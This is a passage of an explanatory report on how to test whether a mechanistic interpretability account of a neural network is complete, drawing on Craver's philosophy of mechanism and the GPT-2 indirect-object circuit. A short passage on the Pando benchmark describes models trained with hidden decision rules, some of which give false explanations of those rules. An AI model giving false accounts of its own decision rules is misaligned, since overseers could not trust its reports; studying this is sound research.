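# Testing whether a mechanistic explanation of neural network behaviour is complete

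## What a complete mechanistic explanation must account for

A mechanistic explanation describes which parts of a system produce a behaviour, what each part does, and how the parts fit together. Biologists explain the heartbeat and the nerve impulse this way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do the same for artificial neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. They can read every number inside a network, but training produced those numbers, and no engineer wrote down the procedure the network carries out. Researchers therefore have to propose a procedure and then test it. In this report, an *account* is a proposed mechanistic explanation of one stated behaviour.

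Testing an explanation is hard because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs under normal conditions. For example, two people might multiply numbers out of sight, one by long multiplication on paper and the other with a slide rule, which multiplies numbers by adding lengths on logarithmic scales. Asked for 24 × 15, both answer 360. An observer who sees only the questions and answers has two *rival accounts* of how each person works, which cannot both be true, and no way to choose between them.

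Other evidence would quickly show whether someone multiplied with a slide rule or on paper. A slide rule can't compute 24 × 0, which is trivial on paper, because a logarithmic scale has no zero. With longer numbers, the person using pencil and paper slows down but stays exact, while the person using the slide rule keeps the same pace but loses the last digits. Shifting one stick of the slide rule by a millimetre makes every answer wrong by the same factor, whereas altering a carried digit makes the answer wrong by a fixed amount, such as 10 or 100. A slide rule set to multiply by 24 also lines up other multiples of 24 besides the one needed.

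The philosopher Carl Craver argued in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) that explanations in neuroscience must account for all these kinds of evidence. His main example is the nerve impulse. Interpretability researchers have since adopted several of his requirements.

Philosophers define mechanisms in many ways, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition with broad support, in which a mechanism is a set of parts whose activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. The arrangement of the parts has to matter, as it does for a clock's ability to keep time but not for the mass of a sandpile, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A part does not have to be in one place, which is important for neural networks because a working part may be spread over many neurons.

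Why a language model came to know the capital of France is a question about its training. How it produces the answer now is a question about its working parts, and this is the one that interpretability researchers mostly ask. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, hold that the field is after mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense. If they are right, the philosophers' standards carry over. (Some philosophers deny that all good explanations are mechanistic, and defend computational or mathematical ones that leave the parts out.)

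### Predicting and explaining

Craver calls a model phenomenally adequate when it turns inputs into outputs in nearly the way the real system does, and he insists that even a highly adequate model can fail to explain anything. Ptolemy's epicycles, for example, predict where the planets will appear in the night sky, but nobody now thinks they explain why the planets move. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it.

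His evidence comes from one of the most successful models in biology. A nerve impulse, or action potential, is a brief swing in the voltage across the membrane of a nerve cell. At rest that voltage is about −60 to −70 millivolts. During an impulse the membrane briefly lets sodium and potassium ions through, the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and then drops below its resting value, and for a while the cell is harder to excite. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the total current *I* across the membrane of the squid's giant axon, the long fibre that carries the impulse:

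$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4 (V - V_K) + G_{Na} m^3 h\,(V - V_{Na}) + G_l (V - V_l)$$

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor. The other three are the potassium current, the sodium current, and the combined current of the remaining ions. Each of these three contains a maximum conductance *G* and the difference between the present voltage *V* and the voltage at which that current would stop. The potassium and sodium terms also contain a factor, *n*⁴ and *m*³*h* respectively, for how open the membrane is to that ion at that moment. The values of *n*, *m* and *h* change with voltage and time, and Hodgkin and Huxley found equations for them by fitting curves to their measurements.

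The shape of the impulse, its threshold, its speed along the axon, the period of low excitability and several other features all follow from this. But the equation describes only when the membrane opens and how far, not how it opens. Hodgkin and Huxley themselves denied that they had explained the changes in the membrane, and wrote that "equations of very different form" would probably have predicted its electrical behaviour equally well. They did have a physical picture in mind, in which three particles must move into place before sodium can pass and a fourth must not block the way, so that *m*³*h* is the probability that a path is open. But they had used two variables for sodium because two fitted the curves more easily than one, and a different choice would have suggested a different picture, or none.

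The gap between predicting and explaining is even wider for neural networks, because the network itself is always available as a perfect predictor. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that one could in principle write a whole language model as a single enormous mathematical function. This function would give every output correctly, but on its own it would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context.

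Craver argues on practical grounds that an explanation should do more than predict. Following the philosopher James Woodward, he judges an explanation by how many questions it lets us answer about what would happen if things were different. A model that only summarises a behaviour lets us answer some of these, within the range of conditions it summarises. Someone who knows the mechanism also knows why the summary holds, and so can work out when it will stop holding and what to change to get a different result.

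Craver illustrates this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube without dropping it into a trap in the tube's floor. Three of seven learned to do it, apparently by pushing from the end farther from the peanut. They kept following this rule when Povinelli turned the tube over, which put the trap on top and made it harmless. The rule was a good predictor, but the chimpanzees didn't understand what the trap did. Craver accepts that a person who only wants forecasts under familiar conditions can do without the mechanism.

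### Sketches, and mechanisms that might be real

Craver calls an account with gaps a *mechanism sketch*. An ideally complete description, by contrast, includes every part, activity and feature of organisation that bears on any aspect of the behaviour. He doubts that anyone has many such descriptions or could use one, since nobody could keep so much detail in mind. Philosophers dispute how much detail is enough. A sketch does no harm if its gaps are clearly marked, as black boxes or question marks, but it misleads if a filler term hides them. Craver's examples of filler terms include "encode", "process" and "represent", which are all common in writing about neural networks. For example, "This component encodes the subject of the sentence" may report a finding about what the component does, or it may mean only that something in the component is related to the subject.

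An account can also be detailed and wrong. A *how-possibly explanation* describes a mechanism that could produce the behaviour, and a *how-actually explanation* describes the mechanism that does. Craver adds an intermediate category, how-plausibly models, which fit what people already know about the parts. This scale is separate from the scale from sketch to complete description. A description of a slide rule that specifies every notch is a very detailed how-possibly explanation of human multiplication but is false of most people, while a sketch with three boxes may be true but incomplete. A how-possibly explanation may also describe the actual mechanism before its author has the evidence to show that it does.

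Research on the nerve impulse shows how an incomplete account can become a complete one. In the 1960s Bertil Hille, Clay Armstrong and others proposed that ions pass through protein pores with gates that open and close. Many colleagues thought this premature. Hille recalled that at meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the word had no mechanistic implications. By the time biochemists had isolated and sequenced the proteins and physiologists had recorded from single channels, "channel" was no longer a filler term.

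### Five demands on an account of the nerve impulse

A researcher must know what the whole behaviour is to tell whether an explanation covers it. Craver therefore asks for much more than a description of the nerve impulse in a healthy cell. He lists five things to find out about the impulse, and each can rule out candidate explanations that the others do not.

*Precipitating conditions* set off the behaviour. A nerve impulse starts when the voltage difference across the cell's membrane drops by an amount within a certain range, either in the cell body or where the axon leaves it. An account fails this test if it predicts impulses for stimuli that are too weak, or none for stimuli that are strong enough. The test rules out few accounts in practice, because people build their accounts to fit these conditions.

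*Inhibiting conditions* are those under which the behaviour does not occur. Tetrodotoxin, a poison, stops the impulse by blocking the flow of sodium through the sodium channels. Removing sodium from the fluid around the cell stops it too. Craver requires that anyone who understands the mechanism be able to explain why in each case. An account in which sodium enters by some other route wrongly predicts impulses in a poisoned cell. An account in which the same channels let through a different ion correctly predicts that blocking them stops the impulse, but wrongly predicts that the impulse continues when only the sodium is removed. For neural networks, a *failure test* checks whether an account predicts when the behaviour does not occur and explains why.

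*Modulating conditions* are background circumstances that alter the behaviour without abolishing it. Craver's examples are the neuron's diameter, the density of channels in a stretch of membrane and the concentration of sodium outside the neuron. Requiring an explanation to account for these conditions rules out one merely fitted to a single setting. Craver quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk's remark that Hodgkin and Huxley could have put their conductances into lookup tables. A table of measurements from one axon reproduces that axon's behaviour but can't predict the behaviour of an axon with half as many channels. An account in which sodium flows in through channels, down its gradient, must make a definite prediction about the effect of fewer channels or less sodium, and that prediction may be wrong. The corresponding check on a network is a *background-condition test*.

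*Non-standard conditions* are mostly those of the laboratory. In an intact nerve cell, the voltage opens the membrane and the opening changes the voltage. The voltage clamp breaks this loop by holding the voltage at a value the experimenter chooses. No nerve in a living squid is ever in that state, but Craver counts its behaviour there as part of how the mechanism works. Voltage-clamp measurements led Hodgkin and Huxley to abandon their early idea that carriers ferry ions across the membrane. The carrier model could not produce the nearly straight-line relation they found between voltage and instantaneous current, so they replaced it with a gate that depends on voltage. Hodgkin also recalled that they could infer only very general information about the class of system from the electrical data alone. The clamp therefore excluded one mechanism but left many kinds of gate possible. Similarly,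 when an account of a network passes an *intervention test*, which checks what happens when someone artificially changes internal states, other accounts may remain possible.

*Byproducts* are things that the mechanism produces but that play no part in the behaviour. When a sodium channel activates, a very small amount of charge moves. This gating charge apparently plays no part in the electrical activity of nerve cells. On the textbook model, a channel activates when a helix with regularly spaced positive charges rotates, and the charge that the rotation moves is equal to the gating charge. An account on which channels open without moving any charged part could match every impulse ever recorded and still be wrong about the gating charge. By the time Craver wrote, however, all the competing models of the channel's voltage sensor accommodated the gating charge, so its existence could no longer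 distinguish between them. A check for such byproducts (Craver cites the philosopher Robert Cummins on their use) is a *side-effect test*.

Two accounts that agree perfectly about the normal impulse can differ widely under the last four headings, so Craver thinks the headings help to distinguish how-actually from how-possibly explanations. He does not think they are enough. A model built from fictional parts could reproduce every feature of the impulse, and he holds that it would explain nothing, because neurons do not contain those parts. He therefore also asks for evidence that the parts are real, such as detection by several independent techniques and an experimenter's ability to use the parts to change something else in the cell. The parts' activities must be causes, so that changing one changes the next, and the account must include how the parts and activities are arranged in space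 and time.

### The parts of a language model, and how to interfere with them

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*, each of which updates them. The numbers the network computes on a particular input are its *activations*. Within a layer, *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block then updates each token's list separately. At the end, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a behaviour.

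Interventions on a network are easier to define exactly than interventions on a neuron. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a network as a chain of equations and an intervention as a change to one or more of them. Suppose that on input *x* a component has activation *a*(*x*), everything else at that stage has activations *b*(*x*), and the remaining layers compute the output *f*(*a*(*x*), *b*(*x*)). In an *ablation*, the researcher removes the component's contribution by replacing *a*(*x*) with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. In an *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, the researcher records *a*(*x′*) on a second input *x′* and computes *f*(*a*(*x′*), *b*(*x*)).

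An ablation that replaces an activation with its value from another input is arithmetically the same as an interchange, but the researcher expects the ablation to impair the behaviour and the interchange to produce a particular new output. If a component carries the name of the country, for example, moving its activation from "The capital of Italy is" into "The capital of France is" should change the answer from Paris to Rome.

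These interventions may combine *a*(*x′*) with *b*(*x*) in a way that no ordinary text would produce, just as a voltage clamp can hold a squid's axon in a state that does not occur in the living animal.

An intervention that changes the output shows that the component matters. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that this does not establish what the component does. It also does not establish how the component depends on the others. They cite evidence that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. The measured effect therefore reflects both the head's contribution and the rest of the network's response to losing it.

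### Craver's conditions applied to factual recall

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, brought Craver's list into interpretability. They object that many researchers stop once they have located something. A researcher shows by ablation or patching that a neuron or circuit affects the output, but does not specify how it works. In Craver's terms, this is a sketch. To illustrate the harm, they cite a finding that certain middle layers of a GPT model carry factual information. A later study found that locating a fact in those layers did not mean that intervening there would edit it effectively. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the layers had been assigned the wrong role, and that nobody noticed because nobody had spelled out the steps from prompt to answer.

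The running example is factual recall, where a fact is a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). The model receives the subject and relation and has to supply the attribute. In one candidate algorithm, inspired by earlier work on language models, the subject raises the scores of all attributes associated with France, the relation raises the scores of all those associated with "capital", and the two together raise the scores of those associated with both. The model adds up these increases and outputs the attribute with the highest total.

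Vilas and colleagues then adopt three of Craver's headings as ways of designing experiments. Input conditions may precipitate, inhibit or modulate a behaviour, and an account should cover what happens in each case. In their example, a model may fail to give a fact because the fact was not in its training data, or because the wording of the prompt kept it from producing something it had learned. Both failures give a wrong answer, but presumably different things go wrong inside the model, and Vilas and colleagues require an account to distinguish the two failures.

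The candidate algorithm that Vilas and colleagues propose can be judged by this standard. If the model understands the question but never learned the fact, the boost from "capital" remains, so one would expect it to name some other capital. If the wording hides the relation, the boost from "France" remains, so one would expect something French that is not a capital. Vilas and colleagues do not state these predictions, but the predictions follow fairly directly from the algorithm's steps. A sketch that only located "where the fact is stored" would yield neither.

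The framework adds two requirements that Craver's list lacks. An account should hold for the prompts real users write, which vary more than those in a controlled experiment. It should also face a severe test, one that would probably show that the account is false if it were. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers ask how likely their method is to show that a mechanism is absent when it is, and that they try the method on systems whose design they already know.

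The other two headings carried over less fully. Vilas and colleagues' framework treats ablation and patching as tools for locating parts. It does not require a finished account to predict how the network responds to them, as Craver requires for the voltage clamp. The framework also omits byproducts. Williams and colleagues come somewhat closer when they ask researchers to map breakdowns and edge cases and to look for behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms. That term is broad enough to include byproducts, though they do not single these out.

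Factual recall is an example. Suppose a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. If the relation boosts everything associated with "capital", the logits for Rome and Madrid should also be raised, even though they don't help produce the answer. If the network instead looks up France and "capital" as a single entry, there is no reason to expect those logits to be raised.

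## Stating the behaviour and the predictions before testing

Before testing, the researcher has to write down the behaviour and what each rival account predicts. For example, if an account of factual recall requires a raised logit for Rome, the researcher has to record that prediction before looking at the logits, because someone who has already seen them can usually think of a mechanism that fits.

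The main example from here on is how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. OpenAI released this language model in 2019, and it has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it favours "Mary" as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of attention heads. They called the task indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the person who receives the drink. The model is tiny by today's standards, but few circuits in any language model have been studied as much since.

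### Inputs, output measure and success rate

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with common first names, places and objects. Each template has two versions, one for each order of the two names. In every prompt, the subject of the last clause (John) appears twice and the indirect object (Mary) appears once. This family of sentences is the *input domain*, and an explanation based on it covers only these sentences until someone tests it on others.

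The main output measure was the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts. But its average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other words, which the logit difference does not include.

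In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used a stricter measure. They let GPT-2 small write a continuation and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. The model succeeded on 79.7% of 300 prompts of the same kind. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which John gave "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. One possible reason is that "the" often follows "gave the keys to" in English. A model that writes "the" fails the stricter measure even if it still ranks Mary above John. In that case, an explanation of how the model comes to write "Mary" has to cover the effect of "the keys", which an explanation of how it ranks the two names can leave out.

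If the model sometimes makes mistakes, the researcher must also choose whether to compare a circuit's output with the correct answer or with the model's answer. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mostly use the model's answer, even when it is wrong, in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. This suits a mechanistic explanation, since whatever produces the model's right answers presumably produces many of its wrong ones too.

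None of this yet justifies a claim about what the model can do. Vilas and colleagues distinguish an observed behaviour from the capacity someone infers from it. An image classifier might separate cats and dogs from inanimate objects because it has formed a general category of animals, or because the animals in its training photographs had different backgrounds. To avoid assuming the more interesting capacity, Vilas and colleagues recommend writing the capacity down as a mapping from inputs to outputs. For factual recall, the mapping is from a subject and a relation to an attribute, over a fixed set of facts.

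The name "indirect object identification" implies that the model can work out who receives something. On the 15 templates, a model would give the same answers if it picked the name that occurs only once, or if it avoided the most recent name in the prompt. A more neutral description is that, on these templates, GPT-2 small gives a higher logit to the name that occurs once than to the name that occurs twice.

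### The circuit as first published

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model follows three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on an ordinary prompt, but replaced what one head sends directly to a chosen later component with what that head sends on a matching prompt containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head mattered along that path. They first looked for heads that act directly on the logits, then for heads that act on those heads, and so on back through the layers. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads this way and sorted them into seven classes.

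| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, through the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the prompt, pick up this signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
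| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when the ordinary name movers are missing |

The evidence for these roles varies in strength. To check that name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. When they patched in outputs with the position signal reversed, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so John now had the higher logit. Reversing only the name signal reduced it to 1.77.

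Wang and colleagues also did not work out why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They left the feed-forward blocks out of the circuit, although the model could no longer do the task when they removed all of these blocks after the first layer. In Craver's terms, their account is a sketch, though they marked its gaps clearly.

### Faithfulness, circuit completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues scored their circuit in three ways. All three depend on running a circuit alone, which they did by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over prompts that contain three unrelated names. Let *M* be the full model, *C* the circuit and *f*(*C*(*X*); *X*) the logit difference when the circuit runs alone on prompt *X*. The performance of the circuit is the average

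$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim p_{\text{IOI}}}\left[f(C(X); X)\right]$$

where *p*<sub>IOI</sub> is the distribution of prompts that the templates generate.

*Faithfulness* is the closeness of the circuit's performance to the full model's:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The published circuit had a gap of 0.46, so it reached 87% of the model's 3.56. Because the formula takes averages before it subtracts, a circuit that is too confident on half the prompts and not confident enough on the rest can get a perfect score.

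Faithfulness also misses redundant parts. Suppose a model does the same job twice, in two separate circuits, and either is enough. One of them alone is perfectly faithful but is only half the mechanism. The omission shows up when the researcher removes that circuit from both the account and the model, because nothing is left of the account while the model still works. *Circuit completeness* therefore requires that, for every subset *K* of the circuit, the following difference be small:

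$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the differences were small. Then they built subsets one part at a time, choosing each part to make the difference as large as possible. This search found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference.

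*Minimality* excludes parts that do nothing. For every part *v* of the circuit there must be some set *K* of other parts such that, once *K* is gone, removing *v* makes a large difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set *K* is included because a redundant part may matter only once its substitutes are gone. Every head in the circuit passed, but the threshold was low, with the smallest effects around 1% of the original logit difference. Later work has proposed successors to *minimality* and the other two criteria, such as the formal statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which do not require searching through possible circuits.

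All three scores use the same *F*, so they are averages over the 15 templates on which Wang and colleagues found the circuit. The replacement values come from the same templates with different names. A circuit could therefore score perfectly on every criterion and still describe a mechanism that the model uses only for sentences of this form. More generally, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes circuits found by standard methods as tightly linked to particular input templates and hard to generalise beyond them.

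The scores also depend on what replaces the missing heads. Geng and colleagues made many circuits of equal size by swapping parts in and out of published ones. They compared pairs of these circuits and checked how often the one with the higher faithfulness score agreed less with the full model on separate prompts. For the indirect-object task, this happened in 6.1% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts and in 24.7% when they were averages. For predicting the letters of an acronym, the rate was 7.8% with values from other prompts and 33.8% with zeros.

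Their measure of agreement is not neutral, because it also runs each circuit with replaced values. Some reversals would also occur just because one measure compares probabilities and the other compares answers. But when values were replaced with zeros on the acronym task, the circuits that faithfulness wrongly favoured agreed with the model about 25 percentage points less often than the circuits they were compared with. A gap that large is hard to explain by the difference in scoring. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of replacement was used.

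### The prediction sheet

A prediction sheet is a table with a row for each test and a column for each rival account. The sheet below compares the published account with two invented for illustration. In all three, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from one name, but the accounts differ on how the model selects that name. In the *repetition account*, which is the published one, the model selects the name that occurs twice. In the *subject account*, it selects the subject of the last clause. In the *recency account*, it selects the name that appears last in the prompt.

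| Test | Repetition account | Subject account | Recency account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Mary is ahead | Mary is ahead | Mary is ahead |
| Failure test: insert "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink | Mary's lead mostly disappears, since both names now occur twice | Mary's lead stays | Mary's lead stays |
| Background-condition test: add words between the first "John" and "Mary" | No prediction until the account specifies how far back the heads can detect a repeat | Mary's lead stays | Mary's lead stays |
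| Intervention test: give the S-inhibition heads the outputs they have on "When John and Mary went to the store, Anna gave Mary's drink to" | John is ahead | Neither is clearly ahead, since the signal is to avoid Anna | John is ahead |
| Side-effect test: use the word "store" twice | The model also marks the second "store" as a repeat | No such mark | No such mark |

The first row can't distinguish the accounts, because all three fit the behaviour they were built to explain. The failure test separates the repetition account from the other two, and the intervention test does the same for the subject account. The empty prediction in the third row shows where the published account still lacks detail.

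Each prediction needs a number before the test begins. For example, "mostly disappears" could mean that the logit difference falls below 1.78, half its usual value. Each test also needs a control, such as inserting "John had a good day", which lengthens the prompt by the same amount but, on all three accounts, should leave Mary ahead. For interventions, Hu and colleagues advise researchers to predict where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change and which should stay much the same. In the fourth row, the repetition account implies that the name movers should attend less to "Mary", while the duplicate token heads, which sit in earlier layers, should not change.

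A sheet is most convincing when it is filled in before anyone knows the results. Wang and colleagues have already published a result for a prompt very similar to the one in the second row, so filling in that row now is not really a prediction.

### Severe tests

Vilas and colleagues ask for a *severe* test, an idea from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false account would probably fail it. If every plausible false account would also have passed, the result is no evidence for the true one, however well the data fit.

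The three circuit scores differ a good deal in how severely they test a circuit. Wang and colleagues compared their published circuit with a simpler one that lacks the negative and backup name movers. The simpler circuit scored better on faithfulness, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the published circuit. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains all the relevant parts. Removing random subsets is a more severe test, which the simpler circuit failed and the published circuit passed. The targeted search was more severe still, and both circuits did about equally badly on it.

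The severity of a test depends on which errors it could catch. The failure test in the sheet would probably rule out the subject and recency accounts if they were false. It would not rule out an account in which the model counts how often each name occurs and favours the less frequent one, because that account also predicts that Mary's lead disappears when each name occurs twice. Testing the counting account requires adding a column for it and finding a row where its prediction differs.

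*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that causal and mechanistic studies state falsifiable hypotheses more often than much other interpretability work. But it rates those hypotheses as only weakly to moderately falsifiable, and judges that many current mechanistic interpretations fall short.

### Choosing data, sites and thresholds in advance

Even a test that looks severe is weak if the researcher can keep changing it until the explanation passes. This is easy to do with large networks because they have so many places to look.

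Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study of failed prompts shows how a search can mislead. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They searched 24,576 features for those that differed most between failures and successes. The top feature was labelled "cryptographic keys" and was active almost only on prompts about "the keys". This suggested that the model was confusing door keys with encryption keys, which disrupted its choice of name, but removing the feature did not improve the success rate on those prompts (it went from 6.7% to 4.4%). When they repeated the search on five random draws of prompts, the same feature ranked first only once, although the model did poorly on "the keys" in every draw.

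Eftekharizadeh (2026) sets out a stricter procedure in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of whether a model that explains its own answer draws on the computation that produced that answer. Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into three sets, using the development set to build each method and the selection set to settle remaining choices, such as which layer to intervene on. The test set was reserved for a single analysis, with the measures, controls and decision rules already fixed.

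Two of the rules apply well beyond that study. The first is never to choose a site because the intervention works there. Eftekharizadeh chose layers by how they represented the relevant information, and only then measured the effect of intervening. The second is not to replace a method that fails on the test set, or keep strengthening an intervention until the output changes, since a researcher who keeps trying will eventually succeed by chance. A failure under these rules leaves the claim "not established" only for that site, measure and strength, and the mechanism may still work through some other route.

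Separate test data help only if they vary the features a circuit might depend on. Testing new names in the same 15 templates can show that the circuit depends on particular names, but not that it depends on the templates. To detect dependence on the templates, the researcher has to hold back whole templates, and preferably other ways of expressing the same situation.

A network with random, untrained weights is a useful baseline. Vilas and colleagues say that an explanation's predictions should at least differ from those for an untrained model. Random layers still pass on a lot of information about the prompt, so a researcher may be able to recover which name occurred twice even though the network has learned nothing. An untrained GPT-2 should have no consistent preference for Mary, so if a method finds a neat circuit for that preference, the method is at fault.

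### Trying a method on networks with a known mechanism

The most direct way to learn whether a test can expose a false explanation is to try it on a network whose true explanation is known. Researchers can build such a network by writing a program in RASP, a small language whose operations match those of a transformer, and compiling it into transformer weights with Tracr, so that they know exactly what each part does.

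*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses this approach to create true rivals, two compiled networks that both detect an "a" followed immediately by a "b". One applies a single joint rule, while the other checks separately whether the previous letter is "a" and whether the current one is "b", then combines the results. The comparison is deliberately small, using all 30 strings of up to four letters as test inputs, but a method that can't distinguish two rivals in this setting is unlikely to distinguish them in GPT-2.

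Compiled weights look unlike those of trained networks, so a method might do well on one kind and badly on the other. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 ordinary transformers, each trained to match the internal steps of a known program. This gives them more natural weights while preserving the known circuit. In its tests, ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, recovered the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing did.

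Geng and colleagues used ten of these networks to test the faithfulness score. In one network, using zeros as replacement values, they compared the known circuit with altered circuits of the same size. In 71.7% of these comparisons, the worse circuit got the higher faithfulness score, even though it agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often on average. They could be sure the score was wrong because they already knew the correct circuit.

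Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, tried to add 30 programs to the collection, and 8 passed their checks. They know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) comes closer to that setting by training a compiled algorithm into an existing language model, but the model may still have other ways of doing the same task.

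Some benchmarks use more realistic models, even though the mechanisms of those models are not known. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods on four tasks and five models by how precisely and concisely they recover the relevant causal pathways or variables. In its tests, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons for locating variables.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a request only if logging is off and the risk is high. They then measured how well an AI agent could predict a model's further decisions from ten examples, with or without the output of an interpretability tool. If the model had learned to explain its rule truthfully, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool. If it gave no explanation or a false one, the best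 tools added 3 to 5 percentage points, while circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues know each rule exactly but do not claim that the models store it as a decision tree. *Pando* can therefore show whether a method reveals what a model's decisions depend on, but not whether an account of the steps inside the model is right.

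## Failure tests

A failure test has four steps:

1. Work out from the account which inputs should stop the behaviour, and write down the expected result and a control.
2. Run the full network on those inputs.
3. Run the circuit alone on the same inputs.
4. Look inside the full network to see whether the step that went wrong is the one the account predicted.

Listing the properties that always occur together in the original prompts helps to find inputs for step 1. In the templates that Wang and colleagues used, the name to avoid is the repeated name, the subject of the last clause and the most recent name. If the network relies on one of these properties, it should fail on inputs where that property no longer picks out a single name. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes the same problem in machine translation. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every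 man is a doctor, a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" in Spanish could be detecting either. If it detects doctors, it should stay inactive on a sentence about a male nurse.

Steps 2 and 3 test different claims. The written algorithm is a claim about what the network does, and the circuit is a claim about which components do it, so either can be wrong when the other is right. Step 4 is necessary because a network may fail on an unusual input for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

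| The account predicts | The network | What this says about the account |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Fails, from the predicted cause | Supports it, especially if rival accounts predicted success |
| Failure | Fails, from another cause | The prediction was right by luck, and a step is missing or misdescribed |
| Failure | Succeeds | The account is wrong for these inputs, or omits another route to the answer |
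| Success | Fails | The account lacks a limiting condition, or the failure arises in a part of the network it doesn't cover |
| Success | Succeeds | Little support, unless a rival predicted failure |

The prompts about "the keys" belong in the fourth row if the account is meant to explain which word the model writes. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that GPT-2 small almost never wrote the right name when the object John gives away was "the keys", although nothing in the published circuit depends on that object.

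If the circuit, run on its own, disagrees with the network on the new inputs, either the circuit lacks parts that matter for those inputs or the method of isolating it has changed what it does.

### Repeating both names

Wang and colleagues ran the failure test from the prediction sheet on their own explanation by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the prompt. Both names are then repeated, so the published algorithm has no name left to output, and Mary's lead over the other name should disappear.

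Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary reduced her average logit lead over John from 3.55 to 1.23, and John came out ahead in 23.4% of prompts instead of 0.7%. As a control, Wang and colleagues put John in the extra sentence instead. Mary's lead then rose slightly to 3.64, so the extra words alone did not cause the drop. But Mary was still ahead in more than three quarters of the prompts that should have made the algorithm fail. Wang and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand the mechanism in these examples.

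Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended the test by running the circuit as well as the network. They generated 200 prompts in the original form and 200 in each of two variants. *DoubleIO* (IO stands for indirect object) mentions Mary a second time by adding the sentence "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. *TripleIO* also adds "Mary sat on a bench", which mentions her a third time.

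| Average over 200 prompts | Original | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network (logit difference) | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Circuit alone (logit difference) | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness (circuit ÷ network) | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

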